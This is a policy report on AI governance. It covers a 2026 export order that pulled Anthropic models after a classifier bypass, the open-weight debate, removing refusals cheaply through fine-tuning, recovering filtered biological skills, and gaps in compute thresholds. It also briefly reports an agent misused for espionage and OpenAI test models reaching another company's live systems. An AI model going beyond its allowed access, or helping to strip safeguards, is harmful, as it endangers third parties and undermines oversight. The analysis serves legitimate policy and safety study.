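Open-weight models were exempt from the licence requirement, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even if their training had taken more than 10^26 operations. The reason seems to be that a licence controls who receives a model, and anyone can already get published weights. Withholding a closed model also achieves little when a more powerful open one is freely available.

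This made the control loosen automatically as open models improved. If a Chinese company had published an open model better than some American closed model, the control would no longer have covered the American model's weights. That is sensible if the aim is to restrict only what a rival can't get elsewhere, but it doesn't stop a dangerous capability from spreading through open models.

BIS abandoned the weights control before companies had to comply, so there is no evidence of whether it would have worked. BIS formally repealed it in November 2026.

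### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anyone could use Fable 5. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

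The main difference was in the classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to also block many requests that were probably harmless. This safety margin frustrates honest users, but it means someone who gets slightly past the classifiers will usually reach only harmless behaviour.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report and issued its order on 12 June, three days after the launch. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't identify foreign users that quickly, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

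On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' nationality, which could make a future order easier to apply to foreigners alone.

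Anthropic argues that the bypass never exposed the model's exceptional skills. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and doesn't say how many attempts the weaker models needed or how much guidance they had. Still, Kimi K2.7 comes from a Chinese company, so an American order could not have withdrawn it.

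The Amazon report may not have been the only reason for the order. Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Anthropic says the government never raised this. Even if the report is right, using a model is different from stealing its weights, because a provider can cut off a user by closing their account but can't recover stolen weights.

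### Was access to a model an export?

The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the Commerce Department's letter. One is a section of the 2018 export control law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department did not rely on the January 2025 control on transfers of weights, which BIS was not enforcing.

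Both grounds are open to challenge. Both contradict BIS's long-standing position that using software over a network is not an export, and Congress would hardly need the *Remote Access Security Act* if BIS already had this power. The military-intelligence regulation names particular countries, but the order applied to every foreigner, including those on Anthropic's staff. The law defines controlled technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not name one.

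Mayer Brown thinks the concern about foreign intelligence services has a factual basis because the models are reportedly skilled at hacking. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order, while Anthropic negotiated. BIS could presumably send a similar letter to another developer, since the November 2026 repeal removed the rule on weights but not BIS's power to issue such letters.

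### Did users move to open or foreign models?

In principle the order is a natural experiment, because access disappeared suddenly and came back 19 days later. Several developers tried to take advantage of the interruption. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with downloadable weights on 13 June and advertised it as a model no government could take away. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe this release as a response to the order, along with a new Japanese model and an open model that the city government of Rio de Janeiro released the next day. The order certainly affected how Z.ai marketed GLM-5.2 and may have affected when it was released, but Z.ai must already have built the model, because frontier models take too long to train.

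Usage figures are a better test than announcements. OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many models, publishes how many tokens each one handles. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that OpenRouter's four most-used models in the week of 8 to 14 June all came from Chinese companies. The order came on the Friday evening, so only the last two days of that week could show any effect.

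Chinese models' share of usage on OpenRouter had been growing long before June. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the share of Chinese open-weight models at less than 2 per cent of tokens in late 2024 and roughly 61 per cent in 2026. The second figure covers only the most-used models, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the rise is far too large and too early for the order to have caused it.

Price is a more likely explanation, since a million tokens of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5. Token counts also overstate the commercial importance of cheap models. If every Chinese model cost as much as V4 Pro and every other model as much as Fable 5, the Chinese models' 61 per cent of tokens would account for only about 10 per cent of spending. Their real share of spending is higher, because most American models cost less than Fable 5. OpenRouter's customers are also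 unusual because they have chosen a service that makes switching models easy.

Isolating the order's effect would require comparing customers who used Fable 5 before 12 June with similar customers who didn't. If the order moved the Fable 5 customers to foreign models, their use of those models should have risen faster than the other group's in late June, and some of them should have come back in July. The effect might be small, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and few companies could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models also stayed online, so the easiest substitute was another American model.

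Some governments seem to have thought the same way. Gordon reports that Japan was considering OpenAI's models for its cyber defences. But in late June the US government asked OpenAI to release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to approved organisations at first, so switching to another American company did not remove the risk.

The order probably matters more for decisions that take longer than 19 days. A bank or ministry choosing a model for the next five years now has to consider that the US government might withdraw it. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Gordon quotes, expects companies and governments to look at European, Canadian and Chinese alternatives until the American criteria are clearer. If they do, some buyers will keep switching to other models even though the restriction has ended. The effect will be hard to measure because many of these buyers were already interested in cheaper or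 domestic models.

### What a user of open weights gets

A user who switched from Fable 5 to an open model in June would have moved to a model that was a few months behind. DeepSeek's V4 performed about as well as American models from February and March, and DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the best models. Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model, came out on 16 July.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills on 23 July. Woodward and Rogoyski report its main results:

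| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 for the strongest |
| Full code execution against 41 flaws in V8, a browser component | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average for the strongest |

The network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The most severe result in the V8 test is full code execution, which lets the attacker run any program. Kimi K3 made partial progress on the V8 test. Its overall score was 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model.

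The gap between Kimi K3 and the strongest closed models matters less for some attacks than for others. If Kimi K3 breaks into a weakly defended network in one out of ten attempts, someone who tries ten times has about a 65 per cent chance of getting in at least once. That is close to the strongest closed models' success rate in a single attempt. The National Cyber Security Centre, a British agency, put the cost of one attempt at a similar test at about £65 in early 2026, so repetition is affordable. It also found that AI attacks are noisy and fairly easy to detect, and a defender who notices the first failure can prevent the next nine attempts. Repetition is much less promising for the V8 exploits, because Kimi K3 had no complete successes there.

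These numbers are rough, since one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The testers had also switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' full capability. An ordinary Fable 5 user can't get that performance, because the classifiers block most of the relevant requests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For a criminal without special access, an open model may therefore be a better substitute for a closed one than the table suggests.

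For a little over two weeks, the restriction probably hurt allied defenders more than it hurt attackers. Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had received access to a Mythos model through Project Glasswing, and no open model could replace its best skills. When the government relaxed the order on 26 June, it started with American organisations.

Restrictions on customers also don't cover what happens inside the developer. A rule about foreign customers would not have prevented what happened in July 2026, when several OpenAI models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company thought was an isolated test, reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face.

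### Removing safeguards from open weights

Like a distilled model, a model with published weights comes without the classifiers and account monitoring that run on the developer's servers. If Anthropic published Fable 5's weights, or someone stole them, anyone who obtained them could run the model without those safeguards and would have something close to Mythos 5.

The model's trained refusals are still in the weights, but they are easy to remove. Training a model to refuse mostly changes how it responds to certain requests and leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place. Someone with the weights can train the model further on examples in which it complies. Each example adjusts the weights slightly to make compliance more likely, and the effect tends to extend to requests that were not among the examples.

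Gomes cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten harmful examples were enough to undo a model's safety training, at a cost of less than 20 cents. The UK AI Security Institute later confirmed that a few dozen examples and a few minutes suffice, and that methods for making weights resistant to tampering don't yet work well enough. The arithmetic makes this unsurprising. Training a model with 70 billion parameters ten times on ten examples of 500 tokens takes:

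6 × 70 billion × 50,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10^16 FLOP

One H100 at 40 per cent of its peak speed does that much arithmetic in under a minute, although a model of this size needs several chips to hold it during training. (Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a different approach, since it tries to leave less knowledge behind for anyone to unlock.)

Gomes points out that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards from closed models too. Qi and colleagues did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Gomes concludes that restricting open weights misses the real problem. This goes too far, because a company that offers fine-tuning can inspect the training examples, test the resulting model and shut it down, while nobody can do this to a model on a stranger's computer.

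The same difference appears when someone misuses a hosted model. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tricked the company's coding agent into doing most of the work of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The safeguards failed at first, but Anthropic detected the campaign in September because it could see the activity on its own servers. If the group had used downloaded weights, no provider would have seen the activity.

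### The case for openness

Open weights give users a model that no company or foreign government can withdraw. Users can keep confidential data on their own machines and adapt the model to their own language or laws. This matters most in countries that can't train a frontier model. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 30 countries had public cloud regions with AI-capable processors. Elsewhere, the choice is often between a small open model on local servers and a larger one hosted in another country. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open models to smaller states as one hedge against losing access to American ones.

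Independent researchers can also examine an open model's weights directly, and competition from free models keeps prices down. Even companies that sell closed models accept part of the case for open weights. Anthropic and Nvidia opposed blanket bans on open-weight models in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

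The main argument for restricting weights is that publication can't be undone. A developer that finds a dangerous skill in a hosted model can add a classifier, as Anthropic did within three weeks, but once it has published the weights, it can only warn people. This argument gets stronger as open models improve, and one of them, Kimi K3, can already carry out a complete attack on a weakly defended network.

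A ban by one country would have limited effect, though. If the United States stopped its own companies from publishing weights, users could download Chinese ones, which many developers already prefer. The displacement rate would be close to 100 per cent for any skill the Chinese models also have. A ban could make a difference only if the American model had unique skills or China agreed to a similar ban. An American ban might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether American law protects weights as speech, and wants any licensing system to include free speech safeguards either way.

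Hoefer separates two standards for deciding what to restrict. A government can ask whether a model adds to what an adversary could already do, which would have counted against the June order if Anthropic's tests are right. Or it can restrict any model with a sensitive skill, however common that skill is. The second standard is easier to apply because officials don't need to track every other model. It also lets them act without waiting for proof that may come too late. But if they apply it only to hosted models, the restriction takes the skill away from users whom a provider can monitor, while people whom nobody can monitor still have it.

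Under the testing framework that the White House completed in August 2026, the government asks developers of the most capable closed American models to submit them for tests before release but exempts open models from American companies, according to Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. The exemption may do little harm while American open models are behind the closed ones in hacking skill. Once they catch up, it will cover models that are as good at hacking as the closed ones but that developers can't withdraw after release.

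## Does removing dangerous training data keep a skill out of reach?

Trained refusals are easy to remove because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. If a developer instead filters that knowledge out of the training data, it might be able to release the weights without giving users the skill. According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights openly.

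In experiments, filtering dangerous training data has held up far better than trained refusals. But someone who has the missing data can restore much of the lost skill, and in the models tested so far the computing cost was around $100 or less. Filtering therefore works mainly against people who can't get the data.

### Filtering text about biological threats

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on an ordinary collection of text and some on filtered versions of it. Their filter first checked each document for technical terms that another AI model had listed from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. About 91 per cent of documents had fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training set. The rest went to a small classifier trained to tell worrying documents from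 ordinary biology. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training the model.

A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word list flagged, 8 to 9 per cent of the collection. Keywords are a crude test, and the classifier restored nearly half of the flagged documents when it reviewed them for the last phase of training.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text might have effects that standard tests miss. Filtering also inevitably removes some useful knowledge, because vaccine researchers need much of the same knowledge as a weapon-maker.

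O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with a multiple-choice test that uses fairly harmless questions as a proxy. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original test, against 25 per cent for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

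O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning, but the filtered models resisted relearning the material for up to 10,000 steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text restored none of the knowledge.

Still, 305 million tokens is less than 0.06 per cent of the 550 billion the models were trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run costs about $50 if the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues agree that extra steps are cheap and expect good data to be the main obstacle. The documents and test questions they borrowed cost over $200,000 to create.

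Filtering seems to work better on facts than on attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic and other harmful text did not consistently make another team's models harder to corrupt. They suspect this is because a model can be rude without knowing anything precise, whereas a technical fact comes from few documents.

### Withholding viruses from biological models

Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. They are much smaller than the best chatbots, and their developers usually publish the weights. One of them, Evo 2, learns to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence. Its developers trained it without genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, so that the public model wouldn't help anyone design viruses that harm people.

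In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans and tested it on 12 others. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely letters the model is choosing between. DNA has four letters, so guessing at random gives 4. Fine-tuning lowered the median perplexity from 3.83 to 3.55. A control version fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria reached 3.73. With so few test genomes, the difference between the two fine-tuned versions was not statistically significant.

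Black and colleagues also had the models predict the effects of mutations in the virus that causes COVID-19, which none of the models had seen. Fine-tuning restored only a little of this ability. The fine-tuned model scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a specialist tool scored 0.8.

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that how well fine-tuning restores a missing skill depends on how closely the new data match the target. Less than one H100-hour of fine-tuning Evo 2 on close relatives of a virus lowered the model's perplexity on that virus to the level of familiar, harmless sequences. Fine-tuning on more distant relatives partially improved perplexity in one experiment and made no significant difference in another.

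Wei and colleagues also compared Evo 2's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. After 29 H100-hours of fine-tuning, the correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.16, close to that of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. But a simple statistical analysis of the original Evo 2's internal activity also reached about 0.16, so the filter had partly hidden the skill but not prevented the model from learning it. The skill was weak, since a correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation, and Wei and colleagues don't think anyone could readily exploit it.

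Undoing the removal of dangerous training data no longer takes much expertise. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a non-expert who did so in a weekend with an AI coding agent, though the risk is probably low because better biological models are already public.

### Models trained in pairs

Calculating a displacement rate for Evo 2 would require the score of an identical model trained with the viruses included, and nobody has published that score. Maiwald and colleagues made this comparison possible for protein models by training them in pairs, one with viral proteins and one without, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their broadest filter removed 4.8 per cent of the training entries.

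Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. As the unfiltered models grew, they got better at predicting the effects of mutations in both viral and non-viral proteins. The filtered models improved 99 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only 36 per cent as much on viral ones. Rathi and Radford (2026) and Roland and colleagues (2026), both of which Maiwald and colleagues cite, found the same pattern in text models of up to 1.8 billion and 5 billion parameters.

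Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they predicted viral sequences as well as their unfiltered twins. The displacement rate on that measure was therefore 100 per cent, at very little cost:

| Parameters | Operations to restore the skill | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.3 to 0.4 × 10^18 | $1 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 × 10^18 | $15 |
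| 3 billion | 14 to 24 × 10^18 | $47 to $79 |

The cost of restoring the skill rises somewhat faster than model size. If that trend continued, doing so in a model 100 times larger than the biggest one tested would cost very roughly $10,000 to $70,000. That might put off a hobbyist, but a company or government could easily pay it. The projection goes far beyond the data, and Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model of each kind. Their tests also measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, which is very different from helping someone cause harm.

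### Other ways for the skill to return

A user can also give a filtered model the missing information along with the question. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. They did worse after circuit breaking, a form of additional training that scrambles how a model processes dangerous material. But every defence, including filtering and circuit breaking together, failed against fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

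A model with a search tool could find such documents itself, but none of these experiments gave a model live search. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone with a search tool could read the documents directly, so the model would add little. Their point is reassuring when the answer is in a single document, but less so when the model has to find and combine dozens that the user wouldn't understand.

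The experiments also didn't test whether a stronger model could write the missing training data, which would be a form of distillation. If it could, an attacker would need only a stronger model that knows the subject and doesn't refuse, not the original documents. In a related experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write deliberately false biology documents, hoping that training on them would make the filtered models even less knowledgeable. The models' test scores often went up instead. The documents may have just made the models better at guessing, so this result is weak evidence about whether accurate synthetic documents would restore the skill.

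A model can regain part of a skill from data that the filter allows. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. This closed 63 per cent of the gap between its score on viral proteins and the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead, so the filter still had some effect.

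### Limits on data, weights and the deployed system

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should treat capability control as a separate goal from alignment. Alignment means getting a model to follow human intentions and values, which depends on context. An explanation that is fine in a classroom may be harmful elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by posing as students. Capability control sets limits that apply whatever the context. Siddiqui and colleagues divide its methods into three layers and argue that none is enough alone:

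| Layer | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Filtering the training set | The filter has to catch nearly everything, and the model may work out the rest from harmless facts |
| Weights | Training the model to refuse or forget | Further training can bring the skill back |
| Deployed system | Classifiers that check requests and answers | Classifiers make mistakes, and anyone running open weights can switch them off |

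They therefore recommend defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that the failure of one does not let harm through. This is sound advice for a hosted model. An attacker who gets past the classifiers still has to get past the model's refusals, and even then the model may lack the information needed to answer. The attacker can't retrain the model, and the provider may notice the attempts.

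The argument is weaker for open-weight models, where most of the protection has to come from the data. Siddiqui and colleagues accept this and call control of the training data the most robust defence for these models. But fine-tuning on the right data attacks the data and weights layers at once, so the two layers don't fail independently.

Critics object that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to remove without damaging the model's general reasoning. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that making a skill more expensive to recover is worthwhile even if a well-funded attacker can still afford it. The experiments only partly support this reply. Recovering a filtered skill costs much more than removing a refusal, but the computing still costs less than $100. Most of the remaining work is finding the data, and the viral sequences in these experiments were public.

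Developers may be able to have both a knowledgeable model and a safe one. Roland and colleagues train models so that dangerous knowledge collects in a small part of the weights, which the developer can delete before release. One training run then yields a full version for trusted users and a reduced version for everyone else. The full version would still need protection from theft.

### Restricting access to the data

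If data are the main obstacle to restoring a skill, governments could restrict the most dangerous datasets themselves. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls of this kind at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five levels, based on how much the data could teach a model about what makes viruses dangerous:

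| Level | What a researcher would need |
|---|---|
| 0, the vast majority of biological data | Nothing |
| 1 | An account whose use the data provider logs and limits |
| 2 | A verified identity |
| 3 | Approval for the particular use |
| 4 | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they run their programs on the data. Only results that pass a check can leave, and a model trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside. OpenSAFELY is already such a system for health records in England. Training large models in one would need far more computing power, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to help pay for it.

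The proposal covers only newly created data, so it would not have prevented any of the experiments on Evo 2 or the protein models, whose data were already public. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes that outsiders can fine-tune a filtered model on whatever remains on the web. New data may still matter a great deal, because the most useful data for predicting how a virus behaves probably come from laboratory experiments, which are expensive to run. According to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), well-curated biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

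The levels are also based on the assumption that a model needs data closely related to the skill. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this, since removing certain virus families from the training data had little effect on how well a model performed on others. But if future models generalise better from ordinary sequences, restricting the specialised data will achieve less, and Bloomfield and colleagues say they would then have to revise the scheme.

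Supporters of open science object that free access speeds up discovery and lets other scientists check results. Past controls give them reason to worry. The US National Institutes of Health uses committees to decide who may see human genetic data, and a decision can take months. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues propose an independent board with clear rules, guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. They also argue that restricting a small amount of data could make it safer to leave the models open.

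The objection is strongest during an epidemic, when researchers everywhere need data on the new virus within days. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a major outbreak. This is probably necessary, but it would permanently release data on a virus already known to spread. The exemption would also come too late to help scientists recognise an outbreak in its first days, unless officials could apply it almost immediately.

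Controls also need international agreement, because a dataset that one country restricts is no harder to get if another publishes it. Such agreement looks distant. RAND's *Rebuilding Trust in Global Biosecurity* (2026) warns that strategic rivalry is already eroding the trust that countries need to share sequence data quickly. Campaigners and academics complain in a letter, published as IT for Change's *Biosecurity Issues in the PABS Negotiations* (2026), that preventing misuse gets too little attention in World Health Organization talks on sharing pathogens.

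## What do training-compute thresholds leave uncovered?

A developer that filters its training data must know in advance which skills are dangerous. Laws on advanced AI generally use a cruder test, the amount of computation used to train a model. Above a set number of operations, the developer has extra duties, such as testing the model or publishing its safety plans. These thresholds cover most of the largest models, but a developer can reach high capability without a very large training run. The biggest gap is probably the computation a model uses to answer requests, which none of the laws now in force counts.

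### Why lawmakers count operations

Regulating models by what they can do would be better, but nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Developers do know roughly how much computation a training run will take before it starts, because they have to reserve the chips. The EU AI Act therefore requires them to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the Act's compute threshold or learning that they will.

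Computation also tracks capability, though loosely. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains that thresholds rely on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computation. Developers supply the computation totals, and Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check them.

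| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | In force | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
| California | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Publish safety information, report incidents, usually within 15 days |
| New York | 10^26 | Starts in January 2027 | Similar, with 72 hours to report incidents |
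| Illinois | Scope close to California's | Starts in January 2027 | Similar, with outside audits from 2028 |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than its figure poses "systemic risk", but the developer can dispute this. According to Gomes, a lower figure of 10^23 helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The state laws also require the largest companies to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* compares the reporting deadlines, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that Illinois is the first state to require audits. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three state laws to work as a national standard, since developers of frontier models will operate in all three states.

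The United States has no federal threshold. President Biden's executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill, would restore that figure. It would also override the state laws, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

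Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so it is above the EU threshold but below the American ones. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24, which is below all of them.

### Fine-tuning a model that starts below the line

Pistillo and Villalobos identify four gaps, and fine-tuning is the easiest to close. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later fine-tunes it on general material with another 2 × 10^25:

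9 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

A rule that counts just the compute used in the original training run misses a model that crosses the threshold only when fine-tuning is included. Biden's executive order on AI didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted, but the EU and California include it.

Some of the gap remains when different companies do the two runs. California's definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computation to pass the threshold. If one company does the first run and another downloads the model and does the second, neither seems to have used enough to pass it.

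Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15 per cent of the original computation. They derive this figure from the Chinchilla experiments, in which a model's loss was roughly proportional to computation raised to the power of −0.15. A 2 per cent fall in loss is about the smallest that can be confidently distinguished from noise, and achieving it takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the computation, or 14.4 per cent more. The second run in the example uses 22 per cent as much computation as the first, so it would count.

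Gomes points out that EU guidelines put a developer's duties on someone who modifies a model only if the modification is significant. This rule would spare regulators from tracking tens of thousands of lightly modified models. But a small modification can matter a great deal for safety. Removing the refusals from a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10^16 operations, or two billionths of the EU threshold.

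### Reusing or enlarging an existing model

A developer can also save computation by training a new model with help from an old one, for instance through distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at up to about tenfold. A model that would take 4 × 10^25 operations from scratch would then take:

4 × 10^25 ÷ 10 = 4 × 10^24

If distillation cut training compute tenfold, a model that would otherwise take 4 × 10^25 operations would take 4 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25. Tenfold is probably too generous for a model with broad skills. Part of the evidence for it is that some student models are a tenth of their teacher's size, but that doesn't show they are as good as the teacher. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models saved 60 per cent of the compute. With that saving, the model would take 1.6 × 10^25 operations and the law would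 still cover it.

The EU counts computation spent on generating training data towards its threshold, but this adds little to the total. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a teacher model with 37 billion active parameters could write 400 billion tokens with 3 × 10^22 operations, 0.3 per cent of the threshold. The student model benefits mainly from the teacher's own training, and the Act doesn't address whether that training counts towards the student's total.

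An earlier bill in the New York State Senate would have covered any model distilled from a frontier model, regardless of the distilled model's own training compute. The final law adopted California's definition instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The earlier wording would have closed much of the gap, but regulators would have had to find out which models a developer had distilled, and a company that distilled a rival's model without permission is unlikely to disclose it.

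Enlarging a model works differently. The developer adds new, untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training, so the larger model doesn't start from nothing. Suppose a large model would take 1.5 × 10^26 operations from scratch and this method saves half:

1.5 × 10^26 × (1 − 0.5) = 7.5 × 10^25

The enlarged model is now below California's threshold. Published savings range from about 20 to 76 per cent, and a saving of less than a third would leave this model covered. The estimates come from small models, and the 76 per cent figure comes from an image classifier, so they may not apply to frontier models.

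Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a lower US threshold for enlarged models, between 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations. It's hard to see why the law should adjust for enlarging a model but not for cleaner data or better training methods, which save computation just as well.

### Spending more computation on each answer

A model can try a problem many times and choose the best attempt, or reason for longer before it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per answer can replace about a 100-fold increase in training. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, that means:

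10^24 × 100 = 10^26

A model trained with 10^24 operations can perform like one trained with 10^26 if it makes many attempts at each problem, but the EU counts only the 10^24 operations used in training. The gains from more attempts usually level off after that, except in mathematics and coding, where a program can often check which attempt is right. On one mathematics test, making ten times as many attempts helped about as much as using five times as much training compute.

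The method is expensive for a popular service. The smaller model would normally use about 10^11 operations per token, so at 1,000 times the usual rate it uses 10^14, compared with about 10^12 for the larger model. The developer has saved nearly 10^26 operations in training, and the extra cost of answering uses up that saving after:

10^26 ÷ 10^14 = 10^12 tokens

A trillion tokens is a billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. A company that expects more use than that would do better to train the larger model. But someone with a few thousand hard problems, such as finding flaws in particular programs, would save a great deal by using the smaller one. A training threshold is therefore least effective against a small group with a narrow aim, which may be the kind of user a safety law most needs to cover.

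Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra computation a model uses when it runs into an equivalent amount of training computation and add that to the total. This would be hard to apply, because the conversion rate differs between tasks and users can often choose how long the model works. If the weights are open, the developer doesn't know how long users have it work.

### Training across many sites or owners

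Large training runs normally happen in one place because the chips must share results after every step, and one failure can stop them all. *Agora* (2026) notes that Meta's largest Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the sites compress their changes and average them. For a model with 72 billion parameters, a full set of changes at two bytes each would take more than three hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. Compressing the changes 146-fold would cut that to about 80 seconds.

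*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet links by participants who could join without permission. Training took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, the largest published run of its kind when Rahman (2026) reviewed the field in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* An earlier internet-trained model, INTELLECT-1, had 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 operations. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute, but this was only a twentieth of the EU threshold, and its performance matched that of a Llama model from 2023.

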